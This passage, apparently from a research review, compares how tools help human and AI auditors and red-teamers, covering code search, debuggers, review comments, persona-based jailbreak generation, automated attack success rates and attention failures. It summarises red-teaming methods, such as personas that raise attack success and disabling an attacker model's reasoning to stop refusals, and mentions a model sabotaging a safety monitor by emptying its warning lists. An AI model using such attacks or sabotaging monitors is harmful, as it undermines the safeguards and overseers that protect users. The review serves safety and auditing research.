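### Search commands, file viewers and debuggers

*SWE-agent* (2024), by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, compared several ways for an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo to search code. The agent resolved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite when a search returned a summary of all the matches. When the search showed matches one at a time, as many code editors do for people, the agent resolved only 12.0%, which was worse than the 15.7% it resolved without any special search command. Shown one match at a time, the agent tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget, whereas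 a person would probably stop and try a narrower search.

The agent's success rate also depended on how much of a file its viewer showed at a time. It was highest with 100 lines, and fell to 14.3% with 30 lines and 12.7% with the whole file. A person can scroll through a long file and ignore most of it, but everything the agent opened stayed in its prompt, at least for a while.

These results may not hold for newer models. When Smytzek and colleagues ran SWE-agent and the simpler mini-SWE-agent on the same 300 issues, SWE-agent's special commands gave no advantage. With Claude Haiku 4.5, SWE-agent resolved 160 issues and mini-SWE-agent 168. With Qwen3.5, they resolved 69 and 121, although SWE-agent often ran out of budget with that model. Special commands can still help an agent that has no others. SHERLOC's investigating model can't use the operating system's commands, and removing its file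 viewer lowered its score for finding the right files by seven points.

A debugger lets its user pause a running program and inspect the variables. According to *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (2018), people still have to choose which parts to examine and deduce the fault from what they see. An agent must do this too, and must also remember to use the debugger.

Yuan, Moss and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *debug-gym* (2025) by giving agents Python's interactive debugger. On SWE-bench Lite, the agents' success rate rose from 37.2% to 48.4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 8.5% to 22.1% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The experiments with programmers don't provide a comparable figure for people, because even the programmers without a ranked list had a debugger. A fair comparison would require people to work without a debugger, which few professionals ever do.

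Newer systems can do some of the debugging for the agent. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes a system that uses tests to reproduce a bug, then guides the agent with a diagnosis of what happened during those tests. The system resolved 75.7% of the 500 human-checked issues in SWE-bench Verified, 2.0 percentage points more than mini-SWE-agent. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it resolved 59.4%, a gain of 8.9 points. The average cost per issue rose from $0.23 to $0.43 on Verified and from $0.52 to $0.64 on Pro.

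Like the tools that worked best in AuditBench, this one is scaffolded, because it gives the agent evidence that the agent would otherwise have to gather. A programmer might find the diagnosis useful too, but would lose the chance to follow up a surprising value while the program is paused. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from observing the running program.

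### Warnings and review comments

Static analysis tools check code without running it and print warnings about possible bugs. Johnson, Song and colleagues asked 20 developers about such tools in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). The developers thought the tools were useful, but false alarms and badly presented warnings put them off. Several of Parnin and Orso's students likewise gave up on the ranked list for the XML bug after too many wrong suggestions.

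A language model can work through a long list of warnings that a person would abandon. In *Enhancing Static Analysis for Practical Bug Detection* (2024), Li, Hao and colleagues had a model examine nearly 1,000 cases in which the Linux kernel might use a variable before setting it. About half of the bugs the model reported were real, and 13 of those were previously unknown. The study shows that models can sort warnings usefully, but it doesn't measure how much the warnings helped, because no agent searched for the same bugs without them. Its results also can't be compared directly with interviews about why people ignore warnings.

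Reviewers may also receive comments written by a model. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 experts, who started some reviews from an automated review and others from the code alone. The experts accepted most of the issues the model raised. With its help they reported more minor problems, but they did not report more of the serious ones or save any time. They focused on the places the comments mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. A reviewer could therefore miss sabotage that the automated review had missed.

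*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The critics' comments helped people find bugs, perhaps because these reviewers had more to gain than Tufano's experts. The tasks also differed, since CriticGPT's reviewers were checking a chatbot's answers, and McAleese and colleagues had planted bugs in some of them.

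SHERLOC's diagnoses are the closest equivalent for agents, although they are meant to help with repairs. They raised agents' success on average, but a poor diagnosis lowered it. Tufano's experts also followed the comments they received, but the experiment did not test what happens when most of the comments are wrong.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models help people with reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. With a model's help, the study's 24 novices understood code at roughly twice their unaided rate, which matched the rate of its 24 experts. The experts gained little, and the model's wrong answers sometimes did harm. Weaker agents also gained a lot from SHERLOC, so an auditor's skill may be a better predictor of the benefit from an AI explanation than whether the auditor is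 a person or an AI.

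## Do the same tools help human and automated red-teamers?

A tool can help red-teamers by raising their attack success rate (the share of attempts that work), saving them time, or leading them to more varied failures. Variety matters because developers learn little more from a hundred versions of one weakness than from the first. Some tools improve one of these measures and make another worse.

### Highlighted words and suggested replacements

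Redwood Research directly measured how much one tool helped people. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. Contractors then tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most.

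The table shows the average time to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals. The hardened classifier had received further training on failures from earlier rounds.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| Hardened | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the time needed by 35% on the original classifier and 41% on the hardened one, so it was still useful when failures became harder to find. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without it.

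This is a white-box tool, because the highlighting comes from gradients. Similar highlighting did not lead the participants in Adebayo's experiment to reject a faulty dog breed classifier. But Redwood's contractors didn't have to draw any conclusion from the highlights, because they could change a word and check the new score. Redwood's experiment didn't test the highlights separately from the list of replacements, which may account for most of the tool's benefit.

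A program could try thousands of these replacements automatically. But in 2022 it could not reliably detect whether an edited sentence still described an injury, so Ziegler and colleagues relied mainly on people. They did have GPT-3 paraphrase examples that contractors had written without the tool, and kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This produced 12,500 more training examples from about 1,500 originals, but only 21% of the paraphrases contained an injury, compared with 46% of the originals. Current language models are much better at detecting injuries in text, so an agent might now gain more from the tool than a person would.

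Suggestions can also help people who have no access to a model's internals. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers try to fool a question-answering model while another model offered suggestions they could accept, edit or reject. With the suggestions, they worked over 30% faster and fooled the model more than five times as often. If someone accepts a suggestion unchanged, though, the success is mostly due to the model that wrote it.

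*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) counted how many failures came from each source. Its tool, AdaTest++, lets a person ask a language model for test sentences, either freely or by filling in templates based on experts' strategies. Six employees of a technology company each used the tool for half an hour. Three looked for bias in a system that labels text as positive or negative, and three looked for wrong answers from a system running on GPT-3.

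They found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. The tool's language model generated 80% of the failures in the first task and 64% in the second. Nobody did the same tasks without the tool, so the study doesn't measure how much the tool helped.

The participants still had to notice what the generated tests revealed. One participant, while looking for another kind of error, noticed that the question-answering system had merely restated a question as its answer. They started a new folder for such cases and later found more. A program that only counted wrong answers would have counted this one without flagging a possible pattern.

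### Personas for programs and people

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing one tool on both kinds of red-teamer. The researchers started with RainbowPlus, a program that has a language model rewrite harmful requests to fit various risk categories and styles of attack. They added personas, which are short descriptions of the person supposedly making the request. Some personas were experts with a motive, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor.

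The program either used one fixed persona or generated new ones to suit each request. The table gives averages over six target models. The variety score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Personas given to the program | Attack success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One expert (historical revisionist) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| One ordinary user (yoga instructor) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
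| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas raised the success rate most, while ordinary-user personas mainly added variety. Generated expert personas improved both. The targets, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind current models, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates. The variety score is also limited, because prompts can use quite different words and still exploit the same flaw.

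Deng and colleagues then gave a version of the tool to 11 people who test AI systems professionally. The participants spent 10 minutes attacking a model unaided, 10 minutes with preset risk categories and attack styles, and 30 minutes writing personas and editing the prompts the tool generated from them. Everyone followed this order, so the study can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of practice.

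Participants who edited the generated prompts more often had more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.79. Those who wrote more personas had fewer, with a correlation of −0.68. Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern makes sense. A program can generate a new persona for every request with little time or compute, while a person with half an hour has to choose between writing another persona and improving a prompt that nearly works.

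Personas also affected how far people were willing to go. Participants often wrote about themselves and then hesitated to make the requests more harmful. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." They pushed further when they wrote about an invented character. Personas may therefore help human red-teamers partly by making unpleasant work easier.

### Instructions and starting material

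Automated red-teamers also hold back, but because of their safety training. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had to turn off their attacking model's reasoning because the model refused the task with it on. They rewrote instructions from five exercises designed for human red-teamers into 45 versions, which the model used to launch 22,500 attacks on five targets.

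When the instructions included worked examples, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% without them. When the instructions defined the harm in question, 15.1% succeeded, compared with 18.7% without a definition. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacking model a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. However, none of the five original instructions was tested both with and without examples, or both with and without a definition, so some other difference between them could explain both results.

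Feffer and colleagues more systematically varied how precisely the instructions named a harm. On average, 18.3% of attacks succeeded with a broad category of harm, 16.1% with a narrower one and 17.3% with one specific harm. The effect varied widely by type of harm. For physical harm, success against the model GLM-5.2 fell from 13.9% with the broad category to about 5% with either of the more precise versions. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best.

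No people took part in these tests, so we don't know how the same changes would affect human red-teamers. Examples might well help them too. But a definition seems unlikely to make a person refuse the task, and it could help them recognise a borderline failure. Definitions may therefore help people while hindering an automated red-teamer.

Automated red-teamers also depend on the examples or strategies they start with, which often come from people. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that programs that start from a fixed set of harmful requests tend to produce prompts close in meaning to those requests. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined requests and tactics that people had written. A program that learned which combinations worked produced more successful and more varied attacks than one that combined them at random.

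However, automated red-teamers can do well without people's ideas. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated red-teamer succeeded 75% of the time when it started with strategies devised by people, 78% when it started with strategies proposed by an AI agent, and more often still when it started with both.

### Manual attacks, scripts and agents

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attacks using 400 days of data from Crucible, a website where people try to make protected language models reveal secrets or break their rules. The data cover 1,674 users and 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand. The success rate was 76.9% for users who relied on automation alone and 63.1% for those who combined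 it with manual attempts.

The automated and manual attempts were on the same 30 challenges, and automation had the higher success rate on 25 of them. But users chose their own methods, and Mulla and colleagues inferred afterwards which method each had used, partly from the number of attempts. Their first rule counted a session with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and one with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who tried five prompts and gave up would therefore count as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones averaged 8, so the comparison may largely be between persistent users and casual ones.

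When people did succeed by hand, they were usually faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues also say that manual solutions were 5.2 times as fast, which doesn't match those medians, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They point out that nobody writes a program for a challenge they can solve in five minutes, which makes automation look slow. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. In a manual session, the user succeeded on the 12th attempt after thinking of an innocent-looking way to ask.

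A person was still behind each program on Crucible, so these results are closer to a study of people with and without a tool than to a contest between people and agents. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports such a contest, though the targets were mostly ordinary software and encrypted files. Teams at a university had 24 hours to solve 17 new security challenges, and 41 of the entrants used an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. The researchers gave the same challenges to autonomous agents in 12 configurations.

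The best configuration scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place. It needed about a fifth of the running time and cost $96 in model use. However, it was the best of 12 configurations, and most of the study's participants were undergraduates, many at their first such competition.

The human participants also had capable models, but often used them badly. They left out technical details or repeated the same question in the hope of a better answer. The agents avoided this problem because they wrote their own prompts and ran their own commands. A language model can therefore be less useful as a person's assistant than as an independent agent, because the person has to describe the problem to it. However, some challenges that required a lot of interaction with a live system were hard for agents but manageable for people.

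Professionals searched more widely than AI agents in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), which tested both on a real network. Each professional found between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities, and together they found 49. Most professionals found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The professionals kept finding vulnerabilities throughout their allotted time, while most of the agents declared themselves finished early, one in under 20 minutes.

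A group's advantage over a single agent may come from numbers as much as from skill. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human competitors and an automated search attempted the same 29 scenarios. The humans collectively succeeded in all of them, the best individual in 75%, and the search in 69%. However, many people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once. Running the search several times would make the comparison fairer if the runs did not all try the same things.

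### Does help widen the search or narrow it?

Automated red-teamers often do repeat themselves, especially if success is their only reward. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model this way and measured how much of its original variety it kept. For each harmful behaviour $b$, $d_b$ is the average distance in meaning between the attacks that the model writes for it. The measure is then

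$$\text{variety retained} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{after training})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{before training})}$$

By the end of training, the three runs had retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial variety, while their first-attempt success rates had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Two of the runs at first became more varied, one reaching 141% of its starting level after the first of its 24 updates and the other 166% after its second. Anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that training widened the search.

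What a tool shows people at the start can narrow their search. In the AdaTest++ study, the participants looking for bias began with a list of 13 topics, such as age and religion. They each picked from it and did no open exploration. The participants testing the question-answering system had no such list and drew on their own lives. One saw a child's maths textbook nearby and began asking arithmetic questions.

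On average, participants with the list created 3.3 topics or subtopics and found 27.6 failures, while those without it created 5.6 and found 19.6. The two groups tested different systems, so the list may not have caused these differences. But a list could plausibly help people find more failures of the kinds it names and fewer of other kinds. Similarly, the code reviewers in Tufano's experiment looked mainly at the places an AI's comments mentioned.

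Suggestions that arrive later may have the opposite effect. Several participants in the PersonaTeaming study said the AI's suggestions were most useful when they noticed they were repeating themselves. They often took the general idea of a suggestion and applied it to something else. Prompts generated from their own personas surprised all of them. One had described a product designer, and the tool generated a prompt asking for a speech that played down the needs of disabled people, which the participant would not have thought of. In a user study, *Vipera* (2025), which combines charts with AI suggestions to help people audit image generators, also helped them find new insights.

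These reports are encouraging, but they mostly describe what people felt. Neither study shows that people found a wider range of failures with suggestions than without them. PersonaTeaming's participants had also attacked the model by hand before they saw any suggestions, so they already had ideas of their own. To avoid anchoring people, a designer could let them work by hand first and hold back suggestions until they run out of ideas.

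A tool can also widen the search within a list of harms without adding to the list. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automated red-teamers search such a list better than people but can't notice which harms are missing from it. To illustrate this, Gaikwad translated 75 harmful requests from an English benchmark into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 of its replies in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe.

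Software did the translating and judged the replies, but a person had decided to try other languages. No agent had the chance to make that decision, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could have. Gaikwad proposes scoring red-teamers separately on how well they search a given list of harms and on how many new kinds they add to it. PersonaTeaming has so far shown gains for programs only on the first measure, while its human participants described benefits closer to the second.

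## How do people and AI agents differ in effort, attention and noticing?

Greenblatt's argument assumes that people can put in more effort than agents and need less help with noticing. The red-teaming evidence on effort is mixed, since professional penetration testers outlasted most agents, but most people gave up sooner than automated attacks did on Crucible. Research on these differences comes mostly from medicine, psychology, data analysis and machine-learning engineering, so applying it to auditors involves some guesswork.

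### How long people and agents keep working

AI agents don't get tired, but they often stop early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that could check their remaining time, tokens and computing budget at any moment, yet left most of these resources unused. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Another tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, then never changed course again, although it had 110 hours left. The paper suggests that agents learned from human text how much work fits into a few hours. They don't seem to recognise that they could reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in that period.

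Agents that keep working often gain little. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents working on AI research problems typically stopped improving after about nine hours, then used a disproportionate amount of computing power on retries, debugging and experiments much like their earlier ones. *AREX-2* (2026) gave agents five hours for each of 188 programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours and DeepSeek-V4-Flash after three, but the agent that the paper introduces was still making small gains at the end, so not all agents plateau early.

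Extra time seems most useful when an agent can find out how well it is doing. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks that must be suitably difficult for another model, and they can check the difficulty only by running that model on a draft. When the agent Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. An auditor can also run the target model as often as they like, but in a real audit nobody tells them whether a hypothesis is right. Anthropic's investigator agent, for example, reached essentially the right answer early and then made its report worse.

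People have sometimes made better use of long periods than AI agents. RE-Bench (2024) gave human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning research problems. The agents did better in short attempts, but people gained more from additional time. Those agents are now long out of date, and comparisons over longer periods remain rare because they need many hours of expert work. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

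How much effort people make also depends on whether they care about the task. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked volunteers without medical training to look for rare targets. Signing a pledge to do their best made people miss fewer targets when they searched for a letter, but not when they searched breast scans for cancer. Stressing the medical importance of the scans did reduce missed cancers. Greenblatt points out that people could "just apply more effort", but a bored auditor may not.

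The easiest remedy for an agent that stops early is software that prompts it to continue. According to a note beside GPT-5.5's result on one benchmark's leaderboard, somebody manually prompted the agent to go on each time it stopped before its time ran out. Such prompts might add hours of useful work to an agent's audit, but a person with a deadline would hardly need them and would benefit more from a tool that shortens the work.

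### Can more effort replace a tool?

If Greenblatt is right, a tool should help an agent less when the agent has more time or runs on a stronger model. Pando is the closest test of this with an auditing tool. In it, the advantage from relevance patching narrowed as the agent saw more of the target's answers.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested how much an agent benefits from experience. GPT-5.6 Sol worked through a series of related tasks, either keeping what it had learned from earlier ones or starting each task afresh. The experienced agent's advantage in its final results was largest with 15 minutes per task and smaller with 30 and 60, as Greenblatt's argument predicts. But its advantage on the first attempt grew with the time per task, perhaps because it had learned more from longer tasks. With only three repetitions at each length, these trends are tentative.

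*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared simple and elaborate agents on machine-learning competitions. The elaborate agents used a harness, which is software that decides what the model should try next and combines the results. The simple agent could use files and commands, and software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. With the same strong model and the same 24 hours, the simple agent did at least as well as each of the four published harnesses. With the smaller model Gemma 4 31B, one harness did better than the simple agent on average, but the difference was within the margin of error. So strong models seem to do by themselves much of what the harnesses were built to do.

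Strong models still benefited from one kind of help, direct access to the data, which they can't replace by thinking harder. In a simpler setup, the model received a description of the data, wrote a whole program in one reply, and saw an error message if the program failed. Letting the model explore the data and run code itself had by far the largest effect in the study, and the strong models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved greatly.

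Greenblatt's claim therefore seems to hold for tools that do work the auditor could do, such as writing 100 prompts or ranking suspicious files. It is less convincing for tools that give access to new evidence, such as a search of the training data. A stronger auditor may gain more from these than a weaker one, because it knows what to look for. Even a tool that provides no new evidence can take skill to use. In *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, Couch and Altman (2026) found that the software and instructions in one data-analysis assistant helped every model they tested except the smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5.

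Agents can also apply effort in a way that a single person can't, by running many copies at once. Brilliantov and colleagues ran three copies of the simple agent on the same machine and ranked their results against human competitors'. The best submission from the three copies beat 71.8% of human entries on average, compared with 69.3% for the best submission from one copy. But the agents had to choose a submission without seeing its hidden test score, and they didn't always recognise their best one. The submissions they chose beat 67.8% of human entries with three copies and 66.5% with one, so about half of the small gain from extra copies disappeared. When the copies could also message each other, the share of chosen submissions that would have won a medal fell from 52.4% to 33.3%.

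Anthropic's pooled auditors had a similar problem, since the coordinating agent probably often overlooked a correct report. A tool for testing hypotheses against each other could therefore be very useful to a group of agents. It would help a person working alone less, because they seldom have ten finished reports to choose from.

### Rare faults and wandering minds

Most of what an auditor reads is harmless, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Kunar and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the pictures and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looking for illegal items caught 92% of those that appeared more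 than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

According to one explanation, people who rarely find anything give up on each picture sooner and become less willing to report a target. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object doesn't change. Signal detection theory measures this ability as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of targets a person catches, $F$ is the share of harmless items they wrongly flag, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose someone catches 93% of targets and wrongly flags 7% of harmless items, so $d' = 2.95$. If they then become more cautious and catch only 70%, the same $d'$ means that they wrongly flag just 0.8%. They have exchanged one kind of error for another.

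Feedback can reverse the trade-off. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of the cancers. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and $d'$ did not change significantly. This change could be worthwhile for an auditor reading transcripts, because a false alarm means rereading one transcript, while a miss could let a dangerous model pass the audit.

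Boredom may explain much of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each do 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had just been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in miss rates between rare and common targets. The evidence depends on people's own reports, but it suggests that a human auditor might catch more by working in shorter sessions.

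Results from letter searches may exaggerate the danger for auditors, who know that their work matters. Kunar and colleagues mention research suggesting that the decline in vigilance seen in laboratories may not occur when professionals read breast scans. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for rare targets as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

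These findings suggest that sorting evidence could help even a patient person who reads everything to overlook less, in addition to saving time. Greenblatt's argument leaves out this benefit. Suppose an auditor reads 2,100 transcripts, 21 of which show sabotage. With a 30% miss rate, the auditor would overlook about six. If a tool put all 21 among the first 42 transcripts, half of those would show sabotage, and a 7% miss rate would mean overlooking only one or two. These rates come from searching pictures, so they are only a rough guide to reading.

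Another remedy is to mix in examples with a known answer and tell people whether they caught each one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that this reduced misses, though mainly for the kinds of target in the examples. An audit team could add known cases of sabotage to the transcripts, but this might not help people notice other kinds of fault.

An agent can avoid the problem by reading each transcript in a new session, so that the harmless ones it has already read don't affect how it reads the next. If it read them all in one session, it might come to expect nothing unusual, as people do, but none of these experiments tested that.

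### Long inputs and missing text

Length causes different problems for agents. Everything an agent reads in a session can affect what it does next, including text unrelated to the fault, such as the distracting summaries in AuditBench. *ResearchGym* suggests that its agents stopped improving partly because they lost track of their work as the record of it grew.

Strong models now handle long sessions better than they used to. Brilliantov and colleagues' simple agent worked for 24 hours in one session and performed about as well as harnesses designed partly to manage a model's memory. But Couch and Altman say that even the best models struggle to notice surprising patterns late in long, messy conversations. A short summary can therefore help both kinds of auditor, mainly by saving a person time and by keeping an agent from getting distracted.

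Models have also been much worse at noticing that something is missing than at finding something that is there. Willison (2025) discusses AbsenceBench, a test in which a model sees a text and a copy with parts removed, and has to identify the missing parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.4 on sequences and 87.3 on poems, but only 30.9 on proposed code changes from GitHub. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.0 or less on the code changes. Both models are now old, so current ones may do much better.

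This weakness matters for audits because deleting something can be sabotage, as when a model emptied a safety monitor's lists of warning patterns. A person comparing two long files by eye could easily miss such a deletion too. Programmers use software that lists every line that differs between two versions. That list may well help both people and agents, since reading it takes hardly any skill or patience.

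### What people miss while looking for something else

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths called nodules. The last case also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Most of the radiologists (83%) did not see the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at its location. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something visible while attending to something else.

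Expertise gives only partial protection. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices who did this task saw the gorilla, but its own research found that expertise can also make people more likely to miss the unexpected. An experienced auditor may know exactly where faults usually appear and pay little attention elsewhere.

Doctors also miss signs that matter, whereas the radiologists were arguably right to ignore the gorilla, which has no medical meaning. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning because they had been asked whether the patient had melanoma.

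A hypothesis can have the same effect when people analyse data. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students invented figures on the daily steps and body mass index of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other produced a picture of a waving gorilla. One group was given three hypotheses to test and asked what else it could conclude, while the other was only asked what it could conclude. The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high in the group without hypotheses, although the comparison included only 33 students.

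*The data-hypothesis relationship* argued in reply that finding an irrelevant gorilla is hardly a scientific discovery, and compared missing it to a meteorologist failing to notice a gorilla-shaped cloud. This is a reasonable objection to a claim about science, but it has less force for audits, because an auditor doesn't know what the fault is and an odd pattern unrelated to the current hypothesis may help them find it.

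Two bloggers gave the gorilla data to language models in early 2025. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (chi-raag, 2025) used the version of the task without hypotheses. ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both plotted the data and reported averages and trends, but neither mentioned a gorilla. When chi-raag uploaded an image of the plot, ChatGPT described an "artistic pattern" and Claude concluded that the data looked artificial. In *OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset*, OpenAI's data-analysis tool also reported statistics and missed the gorilla.

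These were single conversations with models that have long been superseded, so they are weak evidence about current agents, but they show how the same tool can be more useful to people than to AI agents. The main obstacle for the students was that many never made the plot, whereas the models made it without prompting and still missed what it showed. A tool that automatically plots data would have helped the students much more than it would have helped these models.

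### When expectations override the evidence

Couch and Altman (2025) tested this weakness in models more systematically in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*. They secretly altered well-known datasets so that, for example, more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. The models plotted the altered data and then usually described the familiar relationship instead of the one in the plot. They scored around 10% or less, although they could describe plots accurately when the labels were generic.

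None of the simple remedies Couch and Altman tried worked on the altered datasets. They let the model write notes to itself, gave it more time to reason, and had a second copy describe the plot first. They also started the model's reply with the correct description, but the model then contradicted it. Newer models overcame most of the problem without such help. The best score rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A tool designed to correct this weakness would have become much less useful in just over a year.

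The problem persists when the evidence is less obvious. Posit (2026), a company that makes data-analysis software, tested models on realistic faults such as a stuck sensor or invented values lying on a perfectly straight line. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. The models consistently reported the faults when they were slightly more visible, so Posit thinks they mostly failed to see the original ones. Models were also much less likely to notice a fault after adding a fitted trend line to the plot. The trend line is a small example of a tool that hides evidence, and it could mislead a person in the same way.

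Posit expects an attentive analyst to do well on this test but did not measure any people's scores. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) compared models with people on medical images. Ten leading models averaged 73% on typical anatomy and 34% on rare variants, while three medical students scored 91% and 83%. On the rare variants, 41% to 69% of the models' answers would have been right for a typical body, compared with 12% of the students' answers. People were therefore better at noticing when a case broke the usual pattern, at least compared with the models of 2025.

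### Seeing a clue and not using it

An agent can also read a clue correctly and do nothing with it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents would find them while working on ordinary tasks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. Agents found the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%.

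Engländer and colleagues had another model read the reasoning that agents produced after seeing a solution, and it found no case where an agent rejected one as suspicious. Usually, the reasoning did not mention the solution at all. This doesn't completely rule out that the agents thought using the solution would be cheating, because a model trained not to cheat might pass over it without comment. But when the researchers put the solution directly in an agent's instructions, the agent used it much more often. Allowing gpt-oss-120b more reasoning also raised the share of discovered solutions that it used on Terminal-Bench from 18% to 46%.

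Extra tools made agents less likely to use what they found. On repair tasks, an editing tool helped agents fix more bugs but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues think agents with the editor started editing straight away instead of examining their environment. Counting only repairs would miss this side effect. It could do more harm in an audit, because auditors need to follow up on unexpected findings. The models tested were not the strongest available, and the best current ones may be more likely to investigate what they find.

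No people took part, but most programmers would probably open a file with such a name. They might then decide not to use it. The radiologists, by contrast, looked at the gorilla and could not report seeing it. A tool that highlights unusual files might help a person who had overlooked them, but an agent might benefit more from a tool that stops it and requires it to write a sentence about each unexpected finding. Engländer and colleagues found that instructions to investigate every discovered file worked best on tasks with planted solutions.

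Models given narrow instructions fail more like people do. Shin gave four language models 64 written radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a separate, life-threatening problem. The models almost always reported the dangerous problem when asked for all significant findings. But when they were asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two models reported the dangerous problem in less than 10% of cases and the other two in about half. In another test, Shin added a yellow star to chest images and asked the models to count the ribs. Two never mentioned the star.

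These models were partly following instructions, and most of them are now old. Across all of Shin's tests, the effect ranged from minimal to complete in seven models, and one leading model kept reporting dangers despite narrow instructions. But an auditing agent told to investigate flattery could show the same effect and leave a sign of sabotage out of its report.

Shin's remedy was to ask a separate model an open question about the case, which recovered every omitted finding in 24 cases. Yanai and Lercher's students also noticed more when they had no hypothesis to test. A second reader who doesn't know the first one's hypothesis could help both people and agents. That reader could be a model, since a model can review a person's audit as easily as another agent's.

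### Trusting a tool too much

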